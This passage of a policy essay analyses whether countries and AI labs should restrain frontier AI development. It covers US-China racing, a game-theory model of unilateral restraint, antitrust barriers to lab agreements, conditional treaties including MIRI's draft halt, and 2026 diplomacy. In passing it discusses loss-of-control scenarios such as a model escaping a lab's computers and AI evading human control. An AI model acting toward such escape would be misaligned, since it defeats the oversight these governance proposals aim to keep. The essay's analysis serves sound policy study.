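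The American government can also slow Chinese labs directly. In November 2026 new American rules on overseas data centres and stronger defences against distillation were delaying Z.ai's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The United States could combine such measures with a pause at home, though China might then see the pause as a trick and be less willing to join it.

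Other developments could speed up the follower. If AI systems take over much of AI research, a Chinese lab that reached that point during an American pause might pull ahead within a few months. American researchers might also take their skills to countries without such limits.

### Whether a rival's lead would be worse

How much it matters which country leads in AI depends on the danger. If the worry is that a government will use AI for surveillance or war, it matters a great deal who has the best models. It matters much less if the worry is loss of control, because a system that nobody can control is equally dangerous wherever it is built. Even then, the leader may matter somewhat, since one country's labs may be more careful than another's.

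Current evidence gives Americans some reason to prefer their own labs. CAISI found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those on the American models in the comparison, and allowed help with developing cyberattacks. Z.ai also publishes the model's weights, so users can remove the safeguards. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

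Chinese officials fear an American lead for similar reasons. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and obstructing other countries' development. Each government can use the third premise to justify racing against the other.

Many American politicians and companies draw a further conclusion, which is that the government should remove safety rules so that its labs can go faster. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that America would lose the race to China without it. The ban did not pass. Abiri argues that the case for deregulation needs three assumptions, and that all of them are false:

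- A short burst of speed produces a lasting lead.
- Safety rules slow labs down enough to matter in the race.
- Getting there first brings more security than the hurry takes away.

Abiri's best evidence that a lead wouldn't last is how quickly Chinese labs narrowed the gap. In January 2024, the top American model led the top Chinese one by 9.3% on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. By February 2025, the lead was 1.7%, even though America had about ten times as much AI computing power and its AI companies had attracted nearly twelve times as much private investment in 2024. Abiri gives several reasons why the gap narrowed, including falling costs, published model weights, and researchers who take what they know to new employers.

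If leads disappear this quickly, a country gains little by racing. It also gains little by pausing, since its rivals would soon catch up. The same evidence therefore supports both Abiri's case against deregulation and the second premise of the case against restraint. However, it also makes losing a lead less worrying, because a country that fell a few months behind could catch up by the same means its rivals had used.

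Abiri also doubts that export controls preserve a lead, and points out that DeepSeek built a strong model with less advanced chips that Nvidia had designed for China. But the delays at Z.ai and Moonshot are newer evidence that controls can slow Chinese labs.

Abiri argues that clear rules can help companies because investors dislike uncertainty. Much of the research behind this claim is about environmental regulation, which studies have generally found to have small effects on competitiveness. That research is a fair comparison for audits and incident reports, but we can infer little from it about a cap on training compute, which is meant to slow labs down.

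Abiri expects the main security dangers in the near term to be cyberattacks and large-scale disinformation. Later, models may help small groups make biological weapons, and in the long term, countries may hurry to deploy systems that nobody can control. Abiri thinks deregulation makes each of these dangers worse, because rivals soon have the same abilities and nobody has built the safeguards. When every country deregulates to gain an advantage over its rivals, they all end up less safe, which Abiri calls mutually assured deregulation.

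The best reply is that even a short lead can be valuable. With Mythos Preview, an American lab reached a dangerous level of hacking ability first and kept the model from general release. That gave defenders about five months to repair their software before anyone could download a Chinese model with similar abilities. If American labs had paused and Z.ai had got there first, defenders might have had two weeks. Abiri concedes that speed could be worth the sacrifice if a year's lead brought a decisive advantage, such as secure infrastructure. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, even a few months' lead might be enough.

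This is a strong argument for staying ahead but a weaker one for abolishing safety rules. The five months helped only because the American lab was willing to hold its model back. If Chinese labs learn as much from American models as the House committee believes, Z.ai might have needed much longer to reach that level without American models to learn from.

Abiri argues against removing safeguards, so someone could accept the whole argument and still think a country would be foolish to halt its labs while others continued.

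### A model with two countries

A simple model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that affect one another, helps to show when restraint benefits a country. The United States and China each choose to restrain their labs or race. In each cell, the first number is the value of the outcome to the United States, and the second is its value to China.

| | China restrains | China races |
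|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China restrains its labs, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is better for the United States either way, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both restrained their labs. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

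These numbers include no danger from AI itself. Suppose that both countries suffer an expected loss *L* whenever anyone races, perhaps because an accident or an attack becomes more likely. If a catastrophe would cost each country 200 units and a race makes it one percentage point more likely, *L* is 2. The table becomes:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | −*L*, 4 − *L* |
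| **US races** | 4 − *L*, −*L* | 1 − *L*, 1 − *L* |

If China restrains its labs, the United States now does better by restraining too when 3 is more than 4 − *L*, that is, when *L* is more than 1. If China races, the United States still does better by racing, because it suffers the loss either way and by racing at least gets the 1. So each country wants to do whatever the other does, but neither knows what that will be.

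Let *p* be the probability that China restrains its labs. On average, the United States gets

restraint: 3*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

racing: *p*(4 − *L*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *L*) = 1 + 3*p* − *L*.

Restraint is at least as good as racing when *pL* ≥ 1, or *p* ≥ 1/*L*, so the United States needs less confidence that China will restrain its labs when the race is more dangerous. With *L* = 2, it needs to think that China is at least 50% likely to do so. With *L* = 10, a 10% chance is enough.

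Two countries racing may be more dangerous than one, since each has a reason to skip tests when the other is close behind, and more projects can go wrong. Let the loss be *M* when both race, instead of the same *L* as when one does. If China races, the United States gets −*L* by restraining its labs and 1 − *M* by racing, so restraint is better if *M* − *L* > 1. With *L* = 2 and *M* = 4, it gets −2 by restraining and −3 by racing. It would then be right to restrain its labs even if it were certain that China would not.

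The fourth step of the argument can therefore fail even if the first three are true. If China continues, takes the lead and gets the better outcome, the United States can still be better off than if it had raced.

People who disagree about acting alone may therefore disagree mostly about how much danger a second racer adds. Scher and colleagues expect that superintelligence built anywhere with present methods could kill everyone. For them *L* is enormous, but *M* may be hardly any larger, because one reckless project is enough to cause the disaster, so they insist that a halt must cover every country. Someone who worries more about rushed testing, or about a crisis between two nearly equal powers, will put *M* well above *L* and see more value in restraint by one country.

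### What the model leaves out

Most restraints would set a lab back far less than a halt would. If a government checked each finished model for 30 days before release, the lab would lose a month of sales but could keep training the next model. Better protection against theft of the weights might even lengthen a country's lead. The case against acting alone is strongest for long pauses and low compute caps.

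The two countries can also see and respond to each other's choices over time. A government can restrain its labs for three months, watch what the other does and then decide whether to continue. It can also promise restraint on condition that the other joins. In the model *p* is fixed, but in reality an American pause might make a Chinese one more likely by showing that Washington takes the danger seriously, or less likely if Beijing saw a chance to take the lead.

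Nobody knows the real values of *L* and *M*, and the two governments may disagree about them. If American officials put *L* at 5 and Chinese officials put both *L* and *M* at 0.5, China will race whatever the United States does. The American decision then depends only on whether American officials estimate that *M* − *L* is more than 1.

The table also treats the two countries as equals, but the United States starts ahead, so it gives up more by stopping. Britain has so little of the world's frontier development that restraining its labs alone would hardly change *L* or *M*. It might still restrain them to protect people near the labs, or to show other countries that a rule works.

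### Why the labs cannot settle it themselves

Labs face a similar choice to countries. Scher and colleagues say that lab leaders who worry about catastrophe face a collective action problem, in which each would gain if everyone stopped but would lose by stopping alone. Elon Musk has indicated that he is building advanced AI partly because others would build it without him. The obvious solution is for the labs to agree to slow down together.

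An agreement between AI labs to limit their work could be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements to produce less. Good intentions may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court said that such arguments should be made to Congress.

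On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). This may be hard to prove, because courts usually look for evidence of an actual agreement and not just similar statements. But a plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect three times the damage, so a cautious company lawyer would advise against any private conversation about pausing.

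Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Amodei's request was a change of emphasis from 2023, when, according to Abiri, he told Congress that an American pause would only hand power to adversaries with different values.

An antitrust waiver would assure the labs that they could legally discuss when to release their models, but they might use those discussions to protect their profits by delaying cheaper models or keeping out new competitors. For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the idea. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

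In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued guidance that companies could generally share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. Similar guidance could cover sharing test results and warnings about dangerous models. It would help less with an agreement to stop training, which restricts competition much more directly. It also wouldn't prevent private lawsuits like the one in September.

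The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and supervised. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Act in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. A court might question whether the defence also covers an agreement to produce less.

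Whatever form the protection took, a lab could still leave the agreement when a competitor seemed about to overtake it, and Chinese labs would not be part of it. American labs have one legally safe way to act together, which is to ask Congress to slow them all down. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may jointly lobby for a law even if it would reduce competition. If Congress passed such a law, the labs would need neither an agreement nor an exemption.

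## Conditional commitments between governments

If Congress slowed every American lab, Chinese labs could still carry on. One way to deal with this is a conditional commitment, in which a government promises to restrain its own labs on the condition that other named governments do the same.

In the two-country model, a government that restrains its labs while its rival races can end up with the worst result in the table. It can avoid this by promising restraint only if its rival does the same. Both countries benefit from joint restraint if the rival accepts, and if it refuses, the promise lapses and they race as they would have anyway. So a government that would otherwise race loses nothing by making the offer, however little it trusts the other side. It still needs to check that its rival complies, because a country that sees little danger in racing gains most by signing and then cheating.

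A promise to stop only if others stop does harm in one case, when a second racer adds so much danger that a country would do better to stop alone. Under that promise, the country keeps racing whenever the others refuse to stop.

### What the promise has to settle

Suppose the American government announced that it would ban training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP in its jurisdiction from 1 July if China had the same ban in force by then, and that the ban would end 90 days after either country gave notice. That announcement would specify who must join, what triggers the commitment, what each state must do at home, and how the arrangement ends.

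A conditional promise can be worthless if its condition is vague. In 2007 the European Union promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if other developed countries committed to comparable cuts. Governments never agreed on what counted as comparable, and the EU never moved to 30%. Several American states have passed laws on presidential elections with a much clearer condition, which anyone can check by adding up electoral votes. These states will give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once states with 270 of the 538 electoral votes have passed the same law.

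It is easier to check that a country has passed a ban than that it is enforcing it. A cautious government could therefore make its promise depend on both, perhaps by starting its own ban only after inspectors have visited the other country's largest data centres.

Governments can also make commitments that take effect when a specific danger appears, rather than when other governments act. For example, they might agree now to halt large training runs once a model can do AI research without human help. This is easier to sign because it requires little of them until then. But someone has to decide when a model has reached that point, and a lab with such a model would have more to gain from continuing than ever before.

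How a commitment ends matters because labs can easily reverse a pause, since a lab that stops training keeps its chips, staff and data. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty, each on the understanding that the others would stop too. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a large series of tests prepared in secret, and the United States followed within weeks. A notice period gives the other side time to react. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, which is about as long as the 100-day training run in the earlier example.

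### When a treaty takes effect

Governments that want a binding commitment usually write a treaty. Most treaties with many members contain an entry-into-force rule, which sets how many states, or which ones, must ratify before the treaty binds any of them. Each state's commitment is therefore conditional on ratification by others.

| Treaty | Who had to ratify | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others | In force in 1970 |
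| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | 11 parties with two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals | In force in 1989 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Any 65 states | In force in 1997 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | 44 named states | Not in force |
| Kyoto Protocol on the climate (1997) | 55 parties, including rich countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | In force in 2005 |

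A treaty may require named states to ratify it before it takes effect, because it would be useless, or unfair to its members, without them. This gives each named state a veto. The test-ban treaty has not taken effect after 30 years because some of its named states have not ratified it, including the United States and China, which have both signed it. The Kyoto Protocol's emissions threshold gave Russia a similar veto once the United States refused to join, and Russia did not ratify until late 2004.

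A share rule would work badly for frontier AI. By Epoch AI's estimate, the United States has about 72% of the world's AI compute and China has 10%, which leaves 18% for everyone else. If a treaty took effect once states with two-thirds of all AI compute had ratified it, the United States could bring it into force alone. China's ratification would be necessary only if the threshold were above 90%, because the United States and the smaller countries together hold 90%. But with a threshold that high, a group of smaller countries with a tenth of the world's compute could also block the treaty. It would be simpler to name the United States and China in the treaty and require both to ratify it.

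States can shorten the wait by applying a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, as they did for decades with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, starting in 1948. In the United States, ratification needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. A president can make some agreements without that vote, but a later president can leave them just as easily. President Obama joined the Paris Agreement on climate change this way, and President Trump has since withdrawn from it twice.

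### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the treaties that researchers and campaigners have suggested since 2023 and proposes a new one, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It would set a compute threshold above which a lab could develop a model only under "rigorous oversight". Auditors would examine the model and the lab's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and have "authority to pause development if risks are unacceptable".

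Barten described the basic bargain in *Time* magazine in November 2024. The parties, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. Each party would have to make its labs submit to audits and later enforce any decision to pause, but it would not have to stop any lab on the day it joined.

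That second duty would require new national laws. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models with the labs' agreement and cannot order a lab to do anything. An international network would have even less power over a data centre in Indiana, so Congress would have to turn the network's finding into a legal order. The safety institutes that Scholefield and colleagues list belong to the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. China would also be unlikely to let a network of America's allies halt its labs without a strong say in the decision, and if every member had to agree, each host country could block an order to halt its own labs.

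The trigger also depends on tests that are still unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in a test's wording can greatly change a model's score, and that no one can foresee every dangerous ability. They quote the British institute's warning that its evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

Researchers disagree about what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. Luca Righetti argues that a model which fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model which passes is not necessarily dangerous. Answering questions about biology, for example, is different from helping a novice build a weapon. Righetti therefore wants tests that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to supply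 "affirmative evidence of safety". With today's tests, the choice between these standards could largely determine whether labs have to pause, because officials would seldom be able to prove danger and few labs could prove safety.

Proposals also differ greatly in the amount of computation, measured in FLOP, at which their rules begin to apply. Scholefield and colleagues compare several proposals, and MIRI's draft agreement, published later in 2025, falls within the same range.

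| Proposal | Rules begin at | Only a joint international lab may go above | Nobody may go above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | 10²⁴ | – |
| Tolga Bilge | 10²³ | 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Robert Trager and others | 10²⁴ | – | – |
| PauseAI, a campaign group | 10²⁵ | – | – |
| MIRI | 10²² | – | 10²⁴ |

The lowest starting point, 10²¹ FLOP, is one ten-thousandth of the highest, 10²⁵ FLOP. A single H100-class chip running at 40% of its top speed would reach the lowest in 29 days, while reaching the highest in the same time would take 10,000 such chips. A treaty that started at the low end would need to supervise many universities and small companies. Starting at the high end would limit it to a few dozen firms at most, but it could miss smaller models that better methods had made dangerous.

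Wherever the threshold is set, the parties would need to keep changing it. Miotti and Wasil propose that they meet at least once a year in Geneva to review it, and other researchers suggest a review every couple of months. Governments could not ratify an amendment that often. The agreement could instead follow the Montreal Protocol, which lets a two-thirds majority of its parties tighten limits on chemicals it already covers. The new limits bind every party without another round of ratification.

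### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's November 2025 draft would stop frontier development from the start, without waiting for a test to show danger. Scher and colleagues see no point in a licence that an auditor could grant, because they think nobody, "including regulators or an international standards body", knows how to make superintelligence safe.

The United States and China would lead the coalition and form the first Executive Council, which could later admit other states with power over AI development. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions. The council is deliberately small because an agreement is easier to change when few governments have to consent. The small council also gives two governments control over the rules for everyone else.

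Each party would have to apply three levels of control to training in its jurisdiction:

- Below 10²² FLOP, a developer would need no permission.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, coalition authorities would have to approve and monitor the run.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training would be illegal.

At 40% of their top speed, 100 H100-class chips would reach the lower threshold in about three days, and 1,000 would reach the upper one in 29 days. Training the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would take 96 times as much computation as MIRI's limit allows.

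The draft would also require the parties to restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence or that would make the agreement harder to verify. For example, a method for training a strong model on thousands of scattered home computers could defeat inspections built around large data centres. Scher and colleagues describe these restrictions as narrow, but an American government could find them the hardest part of the agreement to carry out. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It won a temporary order, then dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. A ban on publishing improvements to AI algorithms would face the same constitutional protection for speech, and the information would spread at least as easily.

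The research limits exist because a compute cap weakens as methods improve. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a lab could match DeepSeek-R1 in December 2026 with about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, a little over half of MIRI's limit.

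The halt would last until people could develop superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues think may take decades. Labs and customers could keep using existing models, including those above the limit, while monitors tracked the chips to make sure nobody used them for forbidden training.

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept the full agreement at once. They propose building up to it slowly, in stages, and suggest steps that different actors could take immediately. Stages suit governments that distrust each other, because each can watch the other carry out a small promise before making a larger one. A slow build-up fits less well with Scher and colleagues' warning that, during a delay, chips may spread more widely and AI may begin to accelerate its own development, either of which could make a later agreement impossible to verify.

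### A framework first, limits later

Governments that cannot yet agree on limits could begin with a framework convention. Such a treaty sets out a shared aim, regular meetings and a way to collect evidence, and leaves specific duties to later agreements called protocols. A state can join the framework without accepting every protocol.

The ozone treaties are the usual example of success. The Vienna Convention of 1985 did not require any country to cut its use of any chemical, but the Montreal Protocol added binding cuts two and a half years later. Climate diplomacy followed the same pattern far more slowly. Governments adopted a framework convention in 1992, and its first binding targets took effect in 2005, without the United States. The ozone negotiators had some advantages, including a small number of producers and substitutes that industry could develop. Frontier AI also has few producers,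 but a lab has no substitute to sell in place of a more capable model.

Duncan Cass-Beggs and others proposed one version for AI in 2024, the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, which provides for strict limits from the beginning. Scholefield and colleagues describe it as using levels of risk instead of amounts of compute. Only an international joint laboratory could develop a model above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop one above an "unacceptable" level until adequate means of control existed. These categories would not become outdated as quickly as a compute threshold, but governments would have to agree on which models fell into each.

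A framework convention by itself would not restrain any lab. It is attractive mainly because the United States and China could join before either was ready to give anything up, and its meetings might produce common tests and definitions that a later protocol could use. The main risk is that governments would treat signing it as enough. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, also a framework convention, lets its parties decide for themselves whether to ban anything.

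### Objections to a halt by treaty

One objection to MIRI's proposed ban is that its limits are too low, because companies already sell or give away models trained with more compute. Scher and colleagues themselves mention DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, the latter trained with about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone who thinks these models are plainly safe will find it strange to outlaw new ones trained with the same amount of compute. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows which scale is dangerous, that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low, and that the parties could change the limit.

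That reply is reasonable if one shares their estimate of the danger, but it leaves another problem. The limit applies to training, so labs could keep using the most capable existing models, which are now much stronger than when MIRI published the draft. Scher and colleagues thought their agreement would be sufficient if governments adopted it in November 2025, but warned that progress in AI could make it less effective. A halt today would leave labs with models that can already do a good deal of AI research, and the research restrictions would have to stop people from using those models to find ways around the limit.

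Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would deprive the world of the benefits of more advanced AI, hurt companies and financial markets, and end America's technological lead. The United States would lose more than China under a common cap, because American labs could no longer use their much larger supply of chips. Scher and colleagues argue that racing is worse, and that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents put at least a 10% probability on an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

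The survey shows that the worry is common among experts, but not that the 10% estimate is right. People who put the probability at one in ten thousand would weigh decades of slower medical research differently. They might still accept the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, because it would stop development only after a finding of unacceptable risk.

**Governments could abuse the powers needed to enforce a halt.** A state would have to know where the chips are and what people do with them, and would need some control over research. It could use these powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues acknowledge "some pathways for authoritarian risk", but believe the present course is worse. An AI race could itself give a government or company unprecedented power. But that comparison depends on how likely superintelligence is, while the new powers would exist from the day the treaty took effect.

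The treaty might create false confidence. A state that keeps its promise while a rival cheats is worse off than if neither had signed. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme shows that cheating can go on for years. Scher and colleagues designed their agreement for governments that don't trust each other. It would let the United States and China each verify compliance independently. They admit that inspections could expose sensitive information. Neither country can get much assurance without accepting some of that risk.

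Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the London foreign policy institute Chatham House, argues that rapid progress may become feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. Scher and colleagues argue that a draft should be ready for that moment.

The Chernobyl disaster gives this hope some support but also suggests its limits. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted two treaties, one on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping countries that suffer them. Neither treaty limited anyone's reactors. A convention on reactor safety followed in 1994. An AI crisis might similarly produce a quick agreement to share warnings, with restraints following years later or never. It could also leave no time for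 a treaty.

### Where governments stand

No diplomatic arrangement made in 2026 obliges a government to restrain a frontier lab. The two host countries have agreed to talk and to warn each other about accidents. The G20's September 2026 technology principles, like G20 texts generally, are a political statement and create no legal duties.

The American government has resisted going further. At the UN General Assembly in September, President Trump said he would oppose attempts to rein in AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. American officials particularly dislike new international authorities. A year earlier, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. That position rules out a network of institutes with power to pause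 American labs, but it is slightly easier to reconcile with a direct bargain between the United States and China.

**The September agreement.** President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month. The two-day summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Their official texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. Both say the purpose of the dialogue is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", but the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese State Council calls it AI. The difference is harmless in an agreement to talk, but a treaty banning superintelligence would need a definition both governments could accept.

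The incident channel could give the other country time to protect its networks if a model escaped from a lab's computers or a thief stole its weights. It would also help keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the public statements don't explain who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert. The two countries have had trouble with such links before. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

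On 10 November, before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be a modest step towards a conditional commitment, since a promise that depends on whether a model has a dangerous ability needs a test both countries trust. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development.

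The clearest result, by Bessent's account afterwards, was that Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major operations by itself. This is broader than President Biden and Xi's 2024 statement, which concerned human control over the use of nuclear weapons. But it applies only to military uses of AI, so a lab could train a model of any size without breaching it. In the same interview, carried from Reuters in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

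Other accounts of the meeting are vaguer. Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), a Russian-language report by China's state news agency, says Xi called on both countries to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but it also quotes Trump as saying the leaders had not gone into a definition of superintelligence. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened the chip controls that are already slowing Chinese labs. It could also offer to relax those controls in return for verified limits on the labs, though many in Congress would probably object.

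**The Manchester Compact.** Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States after the leaders' summit in Miami in mid-December. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during 2027, based on the four principles he gave to MPs in November. The Prime Minister's Office says Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before Miami. It will also offer its expertise to other countries.

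In the transcript that Byrne published, Burnham suggests that independent verification might involve outside experts working inside the labs, which would go somewhat beyond current practice. He also says that some people at leading labs, worried by the speed of progress, had told him that governments needed to intervene. The day before he spoke, the institute warned him by letter that AI's abilities could outgrow people's capacity to control them, though this remained highly uncertain. None of the four principles contains a compute cap, a ban or a power to stop a training run. The principle of control comes closest, because it requires that people can intervene when an AI system goes wrong, but it doesn't specify who must intervene or when.

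Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on *Politico*'s coverage, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable as obstacles. The G20 also works by consensus, so the United States or China could block the text or weaken it. Britain could instead gather a smaller group of willing countries. They would probably agree on something stronger, but most frontier labs would be outside the group. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) accepts that Britain can lead on preventing a loss of control, but concludes that it needs the support of both the United States and China.

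Britain is putting international agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This resembles a conditional commitment, but it doesn't name the countries that must agree or the restraint Britain would then impose, so other governments gain nothing definite by agreeing. Parliament could change that by passing a frontier AI law now whose strictest limits would take effect only once the United States and China had adopted the same ones. British laws often include sections that take effect later. Google DeepMind would also know in advance what it would have to do.

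## Ways to align national rules

Two governments can both promise to restrain their labs but write rules that don't match. One might require approval before training and the other only before release, or they might count training compute differently. A lab then has to satisfy two regulators, and neither government can easily tell whether the other's rule is as strict as its own.

Suppose a lab in country A has its government's approval for a new model and wants to sell it in country B. The next step depends on how the two countries have aligned their rules.

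| Route | What the governments do | What happens to the model in B |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence without agreement | Each writes a similar rule on its own | The lab applies again, but can reuse much of its paperwork |
| Harmonisation | They adopt the same rule or the same minimum standard | B's regulator applies a test the model has already passed in A |
| Mutual recognition | Each accepts the other's approval as equal to its own | The lab can sell at once |
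| Jurisdictional certification | An international body decides whether A's rules and enforcement meet a common standard | B admits the model while A is certified, and bars it otherwise |

Harmonisation gives countries A and B the same rule, but B may still distrust the officials who apply it in A. Mutual recognition can work even if the rules differ in detail, but it requires B to trust those officials. Under certification, an outside body assesses A's officials, so B doesn't have to investigate every country whose models it buys.

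### Similar rules without an agreement

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared nine frameworks for frontier developers as they stood in June. Six were bills from American states: California's SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, and bills then pending in Michigan and Massachusetts. The others were the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the voluntary commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a proposal Anthropic wrote for legislators.

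Four measures recur throughout. A developer should:

- write a safety framework and keep it up to date
- publish the framework, if necessary with parts removed
- assess its models' dangerous abilities
- take steps to reduce the risks it finds

Stricter proposals mostly failed. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes SB 1047's shutdown requirement, and New York dropped its ban on high-risk releases. California's legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. Illinois kept a similar requirement, and Michigan's bill also has one. After California settled on a mild law, New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards it, which CSIS suspects was a "lock-in effect". The frameworks therefore agree mainly on measures that let the lab decide whether to go ahead.

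The rules differ more in which models and dangers they cover. In May 2026, public estimates put three models above the 10²⁶ FLOP line that most of the American bills use, and about fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, where the EU's stricter rules already apply. The EU's code also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which the state bills leave out. A lab that already follows California's rules could reuse its framework in the EU but would have to assess more risks.

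CSIS thinks the frameworks developed together, because the same companies, campaigners and academics worked on several of them. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then led a working group on the EU's code. Most of the state bills also still use the compute threshold from President Biden's 2023 order. The similarities therefore don't necessarily mean that other governments copied the EU.

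Six of the nine frameworks come from American states, whose legislators often borrow from each other, and none comes from China or South Korea, so the study is better evidence of convergence within the United States than between countries. A draft federal bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, builds on the same measures and would block state laws on AI development for three years.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU as a whole. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the official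 evaluation bodies had the power to act on their findings.

Convergence is the easiest route because countries don't have to negotiate. It is also the easiest to reverse, since a country that relaxes its rule breaks no promise to the others.

### When one market's rule spreads abroad

A jurisdiction with a large market can sometimes set rules that foreign companies follow worldwide and foreign governments later copy. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect, because EU rules have often spread this way.

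A lab facing a strict new rule in a large market can follow it everywhere, follow it only there, or leave. The rule spreads to other markets if following it worldwide costs the lab less than the profit it expects from that market, and less than following the rule only there, including the cost of any separate version.

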